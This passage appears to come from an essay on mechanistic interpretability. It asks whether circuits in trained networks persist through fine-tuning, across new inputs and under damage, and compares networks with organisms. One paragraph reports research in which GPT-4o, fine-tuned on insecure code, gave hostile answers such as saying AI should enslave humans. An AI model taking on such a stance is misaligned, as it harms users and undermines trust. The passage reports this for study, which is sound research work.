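|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Arithmetic, small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

After the model was fine-tuned on arithmetic, its original circuit tracked boxes better than before. The heads also played the same roles, finding the right object by its position in the text. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced the mechanism without fundamentally changing it. But when they searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original 72. Whether the larger circuit is still the same mechanism depends on how finely one describes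 it.

Fine-tuning can also hide a mechanism that remains intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. Some of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, so a model could count the b's in them by counting the a's as before and adding 1. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added operation a wrapper. When the fine-tuning used small steps, removing just 5 to 15 units restored the ability to count a's.

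They found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plots with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. After the fine-tuning, one model included a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never seen twists in its original training. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the second. The first model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists. A model that no longer shows a behaviour may still contain the mechanism for it, and further training on something else could bring the behaviour back by accident.

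Fine-tuning with larger steps changed the underlying computation in some of these experiments, so fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared the strongest connections in circuits before and after fine-tuning. Connections appeared and disappeared mainly in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. Findings about early components may therefore be more likely to hold in a fine-tuned model than findings about later connections.

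The training method also affects how well mechanisms persist. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used both methods to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to answer scientific questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster than reinforcement learning, but it disrupted more of the original circuits and caused more forgetting. The researchers suggest that preserving circuits may help explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. To show that it does, they would need to protect the circuits during supervised fine-tuning and see whether the model forgets less.

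Finally, training a network on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure computer code without warning the user. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests in the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

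Someone who checked only the model's coding circuits would have missed most of this change. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect by adding a tiny set of weights that writes a single direction into the activations. Removing a direction found in one such model suppressed much of the bad behaviour in models fine-tuned on other data. This suggests that fine-tuning can act on a representation that many mechanisms share, much as replacing "France" with "China" changed a model's answers to several questions. Hormones can have similarly wide effects in organisms, but regulation usually limits how far and how long they act.

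### Does a circuit hold for new inputs?

Different prompts can activate different parts of a stored network. Researchers usually find a circuit with prompts built from a few templates, so they can't assume that it also handles other wordings.

Researchers had thought that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small worked by discarding the repeated name. In 2024, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested the model on sentences that repeat both names, and the circuit did better than that algorithm predicted. The model still often chose correctly, using all the heads of the original circuit with some additional connections between them. The researchers had therefore found the right parts, but the circuit was more general than their account of it.

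Parts of a circuit can serve other tasks too. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2023) compared the indirect-object task with one in which a model reads about several coloured objects and must name the colour of one. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model answered only about half of the colour questions correctly, but its accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers made four heads behave as they do in the indirect-object task. They had used an explanation of one task to predict correctly how to fix errors on another, which is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the original prompts.

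Other simplified accounts have failed on new inputs. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, cites research in which a simplified version of a model's representations matched the model's behaviour on the training data but not on a different kind of data. The essay links causal explanation to invariant prediction, which is prediction that still works when misleading correlations disappear. On this view, testing an explanation on varied inputs helps to establish whether it is causal, but researchers still need interventions to find the mechanism.

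How a network's layers interact can depend on the length of the text as well as its wording. Patrawala and colleagues counted how often neighbouring layers strongly opposed each other at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average count was 12.4 at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability", and it rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. A circuit that researchers found in fifteen-word sentences may therefore work under different conditions at the end of a long document.

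### Organs, artefacts and grown networks

These explanations all leave out most of what happens in the network. In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Chirimuuta (2022) argues that neuroscientists have justified such omissions by comparing brains with machines, and that the comparison may mislead them. Her argument matters to anyone who hopes, like Kästner and Crook, to study networks as biologists study organisms.

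She starts from David Marr's three levels of description, which he introduced using the example of a cash register. The levels are easy to separate there because they follow the steps an engineer would take to design the machine. The designer also gives each part a limited job, so someone can understand the whole register without opening every part.

Herbert Simon argued that evolution would build complex organisms from fairly independent modules, which scientists could study one at a time. He illustrated this with two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One assembles stable smaller units first and loses little work at each interruption, while the other has to start again from loose parts and hardly ever finishes a watch.

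Chirimuuta doubts that organisms are so orderly. Evolution reuses old parts for new purposes and gives one part several jobs, and signals inside a cell affect one another in many ways. A computer's designers separate the parts that compute from those that hold the machine together, but a neuron's metabolism, maintenance and signalling are entangled. Biologists now think that glial cells contribute to cognition, though they long believed these cells only supported the brain's neurons. A simplified explanation of the brain may therefore leave out something that matters. Chirimuuta accepts that people may need such simplifications, but thinks they shouldn't mistake them for the brain's real structure.

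Neural networks are artefacts, but nobody designed their circuits, and many AI researchers describe them as grown. Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin argued in 2021 that modern machines such as deep image networks make better models of living things than older machines did, because they aren't as rigid and modular. Chirimuuta replies that comparing an organ with a machine was helpful because people understood the machine. Since they don't understand a self-organising network, comparing an organ with one may be more accurate but less useful. She adds that our ignorance of networks could also hide how they differ from organisms.

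I think her argument applies to only one part of a network explanation. Engineers designed the boundary between the weights and the hardware, so an explanation can safely leave out the transistors. Above that boundary, training can produce arrangements as untidy as those produced by evolution. For example, an engineer would be unlikely to design the layers that partly cancel one another. Layer normalisation is an even better example. Researchers had often treated it as a technicality, much as biologists had treated glial cells, until it turned out to account for part of self-repair.

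But networks aren't hopelessly entangled either. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, most later attention layers hardly changed, as one would expect if the parts were fairly independent. How much an explanation can safely leave out is something researchers can test by changing the conditions, and the answer depends on which changes the explanation has to survive:

| Kind of stability | Organism | Frozen network | Network in training |
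|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | Cells replace their parts and regulate their activity, but neurons may change roles | Weights stay the same, and people can copy them exactly | An algorithm can persist while different heads take over its steps |
| Under damage | Tissue may heal or adapt, often with lasting effect | Later components may compensate in part, afresh on each run | Further updates can restore a function that the training data require |
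| Under new learning | Old skills usually survive, though some fade | Weights don't change | Mechanisms may grow stronger, acquire a wrapper or disappear |
| For new inputs | Regulation keeps many functions steady within limits | The same circuit may work, or other parts may join in | The network adapts only to inputs that enter its training data |
| Across individuals | Relatives inherit mechanisms, with different settings | Copies are identical | A different seed can change the details of a mechanism |
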